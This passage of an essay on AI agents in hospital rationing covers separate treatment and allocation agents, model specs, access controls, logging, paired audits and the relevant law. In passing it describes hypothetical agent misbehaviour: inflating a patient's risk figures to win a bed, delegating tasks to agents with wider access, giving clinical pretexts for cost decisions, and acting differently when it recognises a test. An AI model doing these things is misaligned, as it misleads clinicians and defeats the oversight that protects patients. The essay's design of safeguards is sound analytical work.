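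Piscitello and colleagues found that American states wanted triage committees partly to spare clinicians distress. As far as anyone knows, an agent feels no distress, so that reason doesn't apply to it, though a nurse may still have to take a patient off a ventilator. Segal infers that computers are free of conflicts of conscience, but they can still receive conflicting instructions. If a hospital tells one agent to do its best for the woman and also to keep beds free for sicker patients, the agent has to trade off the two aims. It may simply produce a recommendation, where a troubled doctor might ask a colleague for help.

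Separating the two jobs could work better with software than it did with people. In Washington State's rehearsals, Butler and colleagues found triage teams reluctant to shift their focus entirely away from individual patients. A hospital can assign no patients to an allocation agent and control what information it receives. However, if both agents run on the same model, they may make the same mistake about a patient's chances, and neither would catch it.

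### Two agents and accountable people

These points favor dividing up the work that the ward doctor now does alone:

- A treatment agent works for one patient and her clinicians. It makes the strongest honest case for her, and it discloses to them what it requested, what the hospital refused and who gives it instructions.
- An allocation agent works for the hospital and applies published criteria to all requests.
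- People who answer to the public or to the hospital's patients set the criteria. Clinicians who are not treating the patients concerned decide contested cases and appeals.

The treatment agent acts as an advocate, and the allocation agent applies the criteria. No agent sets the criteria, and so far none acts as an adviser.

On the night with one free bed, for example, the hospital could have a published rule that the bed goes to the patient whose chance of survival it would raise most. If the gains for two patients were within ten percentage points of each other, a senior doctor treating neither of them would decide.

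1. The woman's treatment agent detects her falling oxygen level and drafts a request for the bed, which the ward doctor checks and sends. The agent may choose which facts to stress, but it must include every fact that the rule calls for, even those that count against her.
2. The man's treatment agent does the same from the emergency department. Neither agent can read the other patient's record.
3. The allocation agent estimates both patients' chances from their test results, using one method. The woman's chance of survival is 70% on the ward and 85% in intensive care, a gain of 15 points. The man's is 30% where he is and 65% in intensive care, a gain of 35 points. He has priority, and the 20-point difference is too large for the case to count as close.
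4. The intensive care doctor on duty confirms the decision, and the allocation agent records the estimates and the rule.
5. The woman's agent informs the ward doctor that another patient had priority and explains how to appeal. The doctor decides how to tell the woman. Meanwhile, the agent looks for the next best option, such as closer monitoring on the ward or a bed at another hospital. If her condition gets worse, it files a new request.

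The ward doctor never has to give up the bed on the woman's behalf, and the man's chances do not depend on how persuasive his doctor is over the phone.

A lot depends on the allocation agent making its own estimates. If it accepted the treatment agents' figures, the woman's agent could get her the bed by reporting her chance of survival on the ward as 35%. The bed would then appear to add 50 percentage points to her chance of survival, 15 more than to the man's, and giving it to her would lower the expected number of survivors from 1.35 to 1.15.

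The woman needs a treatment agent even if the allocation agent can read her test results, partly because records have gaps. Her agent might find out that her latest blood test is missing or that she has refused a ventilator. It would also pursue the appeal and the alternatives, which are outside the job of an agent that only ranks requests.

Some people would object that the woman got no chance at the bed. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, draw on the philosopher John Broome's view that a weaker claim is still a claim. They propose a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better odds. If each patient's gain in survival measures the strength of their claim, the woman's chance of getting the bed and the expected number of survivors are:

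$$\frac{15}{15+35} = 0.30 \qquad\qquad 0.30 \times 1.15 + 0.70 \times 1.35 = 1.29$$

Always giving the bed to the man leads to 1.35 expected survivors, so the lottery leads to about six more deaths in every hundred such cases. That seems like a lot of deaths to accept in order to respect the weaker claim. But if the two gains were 33 and 35 points, the lottery would lead to about one more death in a hundred cases, and the difference would be well within the margin of error of any such prediction. Jain and colleagues point out that a fixed ranking repeats its errors on the same people, which a lottery partly prevents. The hospital could therefore use lotteries for close cases, but the people who set the rule should make that choice.

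### When the criteria run out

No published rule covers every case. The woman might be pregnant, or the man might be in a small hospital four hours away that cannot treat him. In the liver survey, 73.3% of people thought AI was less likely than humans to consider such nuances. Crude criteria leave even more cases undecided. An allocation agent that followed New York's ventilator guideline in a severe shortage would mostly draw lots, because so many patients fall into the top group.

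The hospital therefore needs a person with the authority to decide at three in the morning, and a way for the agent to recognize when to call that person. The person also has to judge independently. Mello and colleagues warn that when AI assembles and summarizes the evidence, human reviewers may start with a preconceived idea of the right answer, so the senior doctor should read both requests before seeing the agent's ranking.

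Every case that the rule did not cover should also go back to the people who wrote it, so that the decision about the next pregnant patient does not depend on who is on duty. They will need to know why the agent ranked the patients as it did. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedure requires AI used in medical allocation to be explainable. Without an explanation, neither the patient nor the senior doctor could tell whether the agent had applied the rule or missed something.

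### Small choices that never reach a committee

Most rationing is more routine than a dispute over the last bed. *The Ethics of Rationing of Critical Care Services* quotes the intensive care doctor Mitchell Levy as saying that doctors ration every day through how they divide their time and which tests they leave out. If staff on a ward with 30 patients make 20 such choices for each patient every day, they make 600 in total, and a committee that spent one minute on each would need ten hours.

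The allocation agent could handle more of these choices than a committee could, but only where someone had written a rule. A treatment agent that was purely an advocate would propose every scan and extra hospital day that might help a little. As Tilburt and Sulmasy note, doctors have never done everything possible for their patients.

Given this objection, the treatment agent should work within published default limits, such as how often to repeat a blood test, and request an exception when its patient differs from the typical one, much like Lauridsen's administrative gatekeeper. Where no rule exists, it should show the clinician the better option with its likely benefit and price, and let her decide whether the benefit justifies the price. Some bedside rationing would remain, but a clinician would be doing it knowingly. This also restores the part of the adviser's role that *Beyond Accuracy*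 defends, in which a person weighs the software's estimates.

### Clinics without committees

The proposal assumes a hospital with a governing board, published criteria and a spare senior doctor, but many places have none of these. In Ethiopia, most doctors Defaye and colleagues surveyed had no guideline for admission to intensive care, and a rural health center may have one nurse on duty. Magelssen and Bærøe write that even in rich countries, clinicians may not know the principles for setting priorities and may get little support from managers or politicians.

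In such a clinic, the nurse has to both speak for each patient and choose between them, and a second agent would not change that. But an agent that listed both patients' needs side by side and recorded her reasons could make her choices more consistent. It could use criteria from the health ministry or a professional body if either had published any. This is the best setting for an adviser, because the nurse would otherwise often be deciding alone while tired.

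Software is most likely to end up setting priorities by accident where nobody local has written criteria, because the clinic will get whatever the model learned elsewhere. Those criteria may not fit, since, as *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* points out, some societies emphasize the welfare of the community and others the autonomy of the individual. A ministry that buys such an agent should at least publish a short list of priorities for it, even if the ministry cannot afford committees. Until it does, the agent should present the options and their likely benefits without ranking the patients.

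### An advocate for everyone

*AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) reports that businesses and nonprofits already offer AI tools that help patients fight insurance denials. If every patient in a hospital had an agent that requested anything useful, the number of requests would rise sharply. On a night with ten free beds, doctors might now request beds for 15 patients, while agents might request them for 40. An allocation agent could easily rank 40 requests, but the additional close cases and appeals would strain the people who decide them.

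The hospital could reduce the strain by refusing requests below a minimum expected benefit and by ranking patients on verified facts, so that arguing longer or more often would not help. It should also provide the treatment agents itself. Otherwise, patients who brought their own would get more requests into the queue than equally sick patients who had none.

Better requests do not create more beds, and a hospital may not know how many of its beds are free. *Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI* (Ercole, 2026) explains why wards hold back free beds. A ward that declares a free bed gets another patient to look after, while the benefit goes to the whole hospital. Suppose declaring a bed brings the ward four units of work and risk, and hiding it brings one. If all the other wards hide their beds, one ward declaring its bed barely helps the hospital, so each ward does better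 by hiding its own.

If software saved wards one unit of effort whether they declared a bed or hid it, declaring would still take three units and hiding none, so wards would still hide their beds. Software that detected hidden beds would help only if wards expected a penalty of more than three units. Ercole prefers to make declaring a bed less work, for example by committing extra staff before the new patient arrives. A hospital may have to commit those staff first if it wants its allocation agent to work with the true number of beds.

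## How to hold an agent to its role

### Written roles and the order of instructions

The easiest way to give an agent a role is to write it into the agent's instructions. A hospital might write, "You work for the patient. Request any care that would help her, and leave limits to the hospital." Whether the agent obeys depends partly on the model's developer, because developers rank instructions by who gives them.

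*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, generally places the most trust in Anthropic, then in the business that deploys the model, and then in the user. Claude should follow a restrictive instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even an unstated one, but the more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the business gets. A business may limit how Claude helps users but may not turn it against their basic interests. For example, it may not have Claude deceive users in ways that harm them, withhold information in ways that damage their interests, or prevent them from getting help they urgently need. Claude should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere.

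Suppose Ms. Johnson, Ubel's patient with acid reflux, asks Claude, acting as her health plan's agent, about treatment. The plan could probably tell Claude to discuss only the cheaper drug, cimetidine, as long as Claude was willing to tell her there were treatments it could not discuss. The plan could not have Claude tell her that nothing works better. It is less clear whether Claude could simply never mention omeprazole, the more effective drug. That would withhold information, and Claude would have to judge whether doing so damaged her interests.

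These protections fit a hospital less well, because the person typing there is usually a doctor. The hospital is the business, the doctor is the user, and the patient is neither. Claude should still care about the patient's wellbeing and refuse instructions that would seriously harm her, but its duty to disclose what it cannot help with is to the doctor. A hospital that wants the agent to be the patient's advocate should therefore name the patient as the person it serves. The hospital should also check which model it is buying, since Anthropic has some specialized models that do not fully fit the constitution.

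OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then those from users. OpenAI gave businesses broad latitude, trusting that any that restricted users too much would "be less competitive in an open market". Competition may restrain shops in this way, but a woman in hospital with pneumonia cannot easily go elsewhere. In one of the document's examples, a store has told its agent not to bring up other stores, and when a customer asks for a competitor's product, the approved reply offers the store's own instead. An agent that treated a hospital's drug list the same way would leave Ms. Johnson with cimetidine.

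The 2025 version also barred models from pursuing goals that their instructions did not imply, such as acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality". This rule would have forbidden an agent from deciding by itself to protect society's health budget, but not from saving money when its hospital had told it to.

OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that revision with an earlier version and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment for situations their instructions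 do not address. If a hospital's prompt does not mention scarcity, the model will rely on its own judgment even in a case as difficult as two patients needing one bed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Models do not always follow such documents. When OpenAI tested its models against the whole Spec, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures do not show how often current models would fail in patient care, because the tests also covered matters such as tone and newer models have since appeared. But OpenAI still acknowledges in the new version of the Spec that its deployed models do not fully reflect it, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

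### Separate permissions, records and memory

Access controls work even when a model ignores its instructions, because the agent cannot use what it cannot reach. A hospital with one agent for each patient and another for allocation could divide access like this:

| | Treatment agent | Allocation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | Its own patient's record and the published criteria | Test results and other facts that the criteria call for, and the number of free beds |
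| Cannot read | Other patients' records and, before it files a request, the number of free beds | Treatment agents' drafts, and who is paying for each patient |
| Can do | Draft requests and appeals | Rank requests and record the reasons |
| Cannot do | Change test results or rankings | Edit a patient's chart or withdraw a request |

The number of free beds is on the list because a treatment agent that knew there was only one left might hold back its request, as the ward doctor was tempted to do. After a refusal, the agent needs the number to look for alternatives.

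In security engineering, least privilege means that each program gets only the access its job requires. OpenAI's 2025 rules apply a similar idea to an agent's freedom to act. The agent and its user agree on which tasks the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. They record these terms in a form with fields for the permitted tools, deadline and maximum cost, so that software can enforce them. When a timer in the agreement runs out, the agent must stop until someone approves a new agreement. Any helper agents must follow the same terms.

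OpenAI's example for the cost field is a traveler who approves a $4,000 budget for his own trip. In a hospital, however, a manager who enters a maximum cost for a patient's treatment is setting a rationing rule, which should be included in the published criteria, where patients and doctors can find it.

Memory is easier to overlook. Suppose one agent works for many patients and requests intensive care for ten people over 80 during a winter, and the hospital refuses nine of them. If the agent remembers this, it may not request a bed for the eleventh, who then goes without one and has no refusal to appeal. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec warns models not to overgeneralize from past context. A separate memory for each patient is more reliable than a warning, but it would prevent the agent from noticing patterns across patients, and nine refusals might show that the criteria treat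 older people badly. The people who write the criteria should therefore look for such patterns in the allocation agent's records.

Information can still leak if, for example, a nurse writes "unit full, manage on ward" in the woman's chart, where her agent will read it. An agent might also delegate a task it isn't permitted to do to an agent with wider access. Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec forbids models from getting around restrictions this way, but a hospital should block it in its software as well. Permissions don't change the priorities a model acquired in training.

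### A published reason for every limit

A hospital can also require an agent to justify each limit. The agent may withhold useful care because of cost or scarcity only if it cites a published, dated criterion. It must show the withheld option to the clinician and the patient, and log it. For Ms. Johnson, an invented entry might look like this:

- **Withheld:** omeprazole, which would probably relieve her symptoms better
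- **Criterion:** cimetidine first for ordinary reflux, adopted by the plan's drug committee on March 1, 2026, for review by March 1, 2027
- **Exceptions checked:** severe reflux, *H. pylori* infection
- **Shown to:** her doctor and Ms. Johnson
- **Next step:** omeprazole if she is no better in two weeks, or an appeal now

An agent whose instructions only tell it to "take cost into account" would have no rule to cite, so it would have to show the doctor both drugs and let her choose. A rule's date lets a reviewer check which version applied, and a review date makes it less likely that a rule written for a winter shortage will still limit care in July. The requirement to cite a rule also goes further than Anthropic's default, under which Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, so a hospital that uses Claude would need to instruct it to explain.

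An agent can get around the rule by giving a clinical reason for a decision it based on cost, much as the model in *Loyalty Capture* gave a business reason for protecting a bonus. *Six Interventions* proposes a separate module as a partial remedy. The module would question an agent's decisions on ethical grounds and record the inputs, outputs, reasoning and exchanges between agents, but nobody has yet reported a test of it. A hospital may also be unable to obtain the reasoning. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, some models reason in hidden text that the company does not show to businesses or users, except perhaps in summary.

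The log could also grow too long to be useful. If agents on a ward made 600 small choices a day, they would add about 18,000 entries a month. *Six Interventions* predicts that ethics committees will face too many documented trade-offs and recommends giving them special tools and training. A hospital could log everything but show clinicians and patients only the options whose expected benefit passed a published minimum, and have someone read a random sample of the rest.

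Even a complete log contains only the options the agent considered. If the agent never thought of referring the man with protein in his urine to a kidney specialist, the referral won't appear in the log.

### Audits that change one detail

An auditor can give an agent the same case twice, changing only who pays, what the treatment costs or who makes the decision. The auditor should decide beforehand which differences in the agent's answers are acceptable. A treatment agent may give a patient on Medicaid different information about coverage, but its assessment of which treatment is best for her should not change. Changing only the decision-maker, from a ward doctor to a committee, would also test for the framing effect that the rare-disease study could not isolate.

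Small differences matter when an agent sees many patients. Suppose it recommends a specialist for 80% of privately insured patients and for 77% of otherwise similar patients on Medicaid. In a hospital chain with 10,000 such Medicaid patients, 300 people would miss a referral. If the auditor uses different cases for the two groups, the number needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.77 \times 0.23)}{(0.80 - 0.77)^2} \approx 2{,}940$$

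The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of detecting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance, known as its power, of detecting the difference if it exists. With 200 cases in each group, the audit would have 80% power only if the rate fell to about 68%. A small audit that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that the agent treats both groups alike.

Pairing the cases reduces the number needed. Patients differ in how badly they need a specialist, and in unpaired groups those differences can hide the effect of insurance. When the same patient appears in both versions, they cancel out. A patient with obvious kidney failure gets a referral either way, so only the cases in which the recommendation changes are informative. If *d* is the share of cases that change in either direction, the number of pairs needed is about:

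$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times d}{(0.80 - 0.77)^2}$$

Suppose 5% of patients lose the referral when the payer changes to Medicaid and 2% gain one. Then *d* is 7%, the net fall is still three percentage points, and the auditor needs about 610 cases, each run twice, for a total of 1,220 runs instead of 5,880. Some of the changes will be noise, since the models that Chandak and colleagues tested changed their recommendation in 3% of exact repeats. If the answers to the two versions were unrelated, *d* would be about 34%, and the auditor would need as many pairs as the unpaired design needs cases per group.

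Rewording 50 cases a dozen times does not give an auditor 600 independent cases, because the versions of one case will tend to produce the same answer. Testing many details also makes false alarms more likely. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. Setting each test at 1% lowers that to about 5% but raises the number of pairs needed from about 610 to 910.

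The results apply only to the model that the auditor tested, so a hospital should repeat the audit whenever the agent's model, instructions or tools change. OpenAI, for example, introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026 and plans to retire it there on December 23, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The hospital should also build the cases from real records and run them through its usual software, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. OpenAI's new Spec requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when they seem to be in an evaluation, but a model may not follow that requirement.

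Paired audits miss some serious problems. In *Regulatory Gap in Health Tech*, Becker describes an algorithm that assigned extra help to patients but underestimated the needs of Black patients. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues traced the error to the algorithm's use of health spending as a measure of illness. Spending was lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients. The algorithm did not use race, so an auditor who changed only the race in a record would have missed the error. A paired audit would also miss the omitted kidney referral, because it would be absent from both versions. To find such errors, auditors have to compare an agent's decisions with patients' actual health or with the advice of independent specialists.

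### Payment that does not reward refusals

Medicare's WISeR pilot pays its contractors more when they refuse more requests. An insurer or hospital could instead pay a fixed price per review, whatever the outcome.

Other incentives would remain. A fixed price per review rewards haste. An insurer that benefits from refusals may also drop a vendor that approves too much, and the vendor will adjust its software knowing this. The developer may have trained the agent to reduce spending or shorten hospital stays, so the contract should disclose any such targets and rule out bonuses tied to them. A clinic that earns a fee for each approved procedure has the opposite incentive, so its treatment agent should be checked just as closely for exaggeration.

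### A named person who can declare a crisis

During the pandemic, official declarations of a crisis often came late or not at all, and bedside clinicians had to improvise. An agent could make the opposite mistake and treat every full unit as a crisis. To prevent both, a hospital could authorize one person on each shift, plus a deputy, to switch the allocation agent to crisis rules. The software would reject the switch from anyone else, including another agent.

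The switch should expire, perhaps after 24 hours, unless that person renews it and records why. When it expires, the allocation agent should return to the ordinary rules and reassess everyone refused care under the crisis rules who still needs it. Without reassessment, a patient who lost a place on Tuesday could still be waiting on Friday because of a shortage that ended on Wednesday.

An expiry date cannot make reluctant administrators declare a crisis. Intensive care doctors could have the right to demand a written answer within an hour, so that an administrator who refused would at least have to be named and give a reason. Even then, a declaration at one hospital would not help patients elsewhere in the region unless the region's hospitals shared their rules and their list of requests.

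### What human reviewers catch

Most safeguards for medical AI end with a person who can overrule it, but some reviewers barely look at the cases they decide. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that these reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. That is a fair point about the harm, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical record.

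Reviewers who do look may still defer to the software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Judging a mammogram is different from judging who needs a bed, and neither case measures how often clinicians approve an agent's proposals about scarce care without thinking. Still, both are reasons not to assume that a signature means someone checked the proposal.

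The approval rate does not settle the question either. If a doctor approves 98% of an agent's proposals, the agent may be very good or the doctor may not be reading them. A hospital could find out by mixing, for example, 50 deliberately wrong proposals into a month's work, with software that stops any of them from reaching a patient. If the doctor catches 20, she catches 40% of such errors. If the agent makes similar mistakes in 50 of 1,000 real proposals, about 30 of those mistakes will get past her.

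Reviewing fewer of an agent's actions may improve the result. OpenAI warned in its 2025 rules that asking people to confirm trivial actions can get them used to approving everything. *Six Interventions* proposes triggering human review at defined thresholds, such as a high-risk or irreversible step, and recording who made the decision. On that basis, a doctor should review every refusal of an intensive care bed but not every blood test repeated at the standard interval. She should also write down her own judgment before she sees the agent's.

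### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the field may refuse, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only group data, and state regulators must be able to inspect it. The law sets no minimum time for a review, so a reviewer could formally comply while hardly looking at the record.

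Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, face rules that come closer to requiring a published reason for every limit. Since 2024 they have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. They may add their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and they must publish these additions along with the evidence for them. A physician or other suitable professional must review refusals based on medical necessity. CMS said in February 2024 that plans may use algorithms to help with these decisions but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. It also ruled out using AI to shift published criteria over time, which matters because a model update can change an agent's decisions without anyone rewriting a rule.

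In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that covers hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. The rule prohibits them from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions about patient care, including paper tools. From May 2025, it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A search for such tools would have missed the algorithm in Becker's example, because race was not an input, but the general prohibition would still have applied. The rule does not list income or type of insurance as protected characteristics.

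Becker argued in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration could not regulate allocation algorithms as medical devices, because they concern the administration of care. Vendors did not have to tell regulators or hospitals how they had developed these algorithms. The line between a medical device and an administrative tool is harder to draw for an agent that both assesses a patient's condition and requests a bed for her.

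The European Union's AI Act classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, build in logging and design the systems so that people can oversee them, taking into account that they may rely too much on the output. Hospitals will have to assign competent people to oversee the systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices.

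These laws largely let the organization that deploys a treatment agent decide whose interests it serves. Suppose a hospital in California tells its agent to propose the cheaper of two antibiotics and never mention the slightly better one. SB 1120 does not apply, because no insurer has reviewed anything, and the Medicare Advantage rules do not apply either. The nondiscrimination rule does not help if the agent treats every patient this way. In Europe, choosing an antibiotic on an ordinary ward would not make the agent high-risk as emergency triage would, though it might count as high-risk if it were a medical device.

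These laws also don't require hospitals to separate treatment agents from allocation agents, show patients the options that an agent withheld for cost, or set an expiry date for crisis rules. A hospital can adopt these measures itself and write them into its vendor contracts. Until it does, the patient has to rely mostly on the law of informed consent, which may require her doctor to discuss reasonable alternatives. But if the agent withheld the better antibiotic, the doctor can discuss it only if she thinks of it herself.
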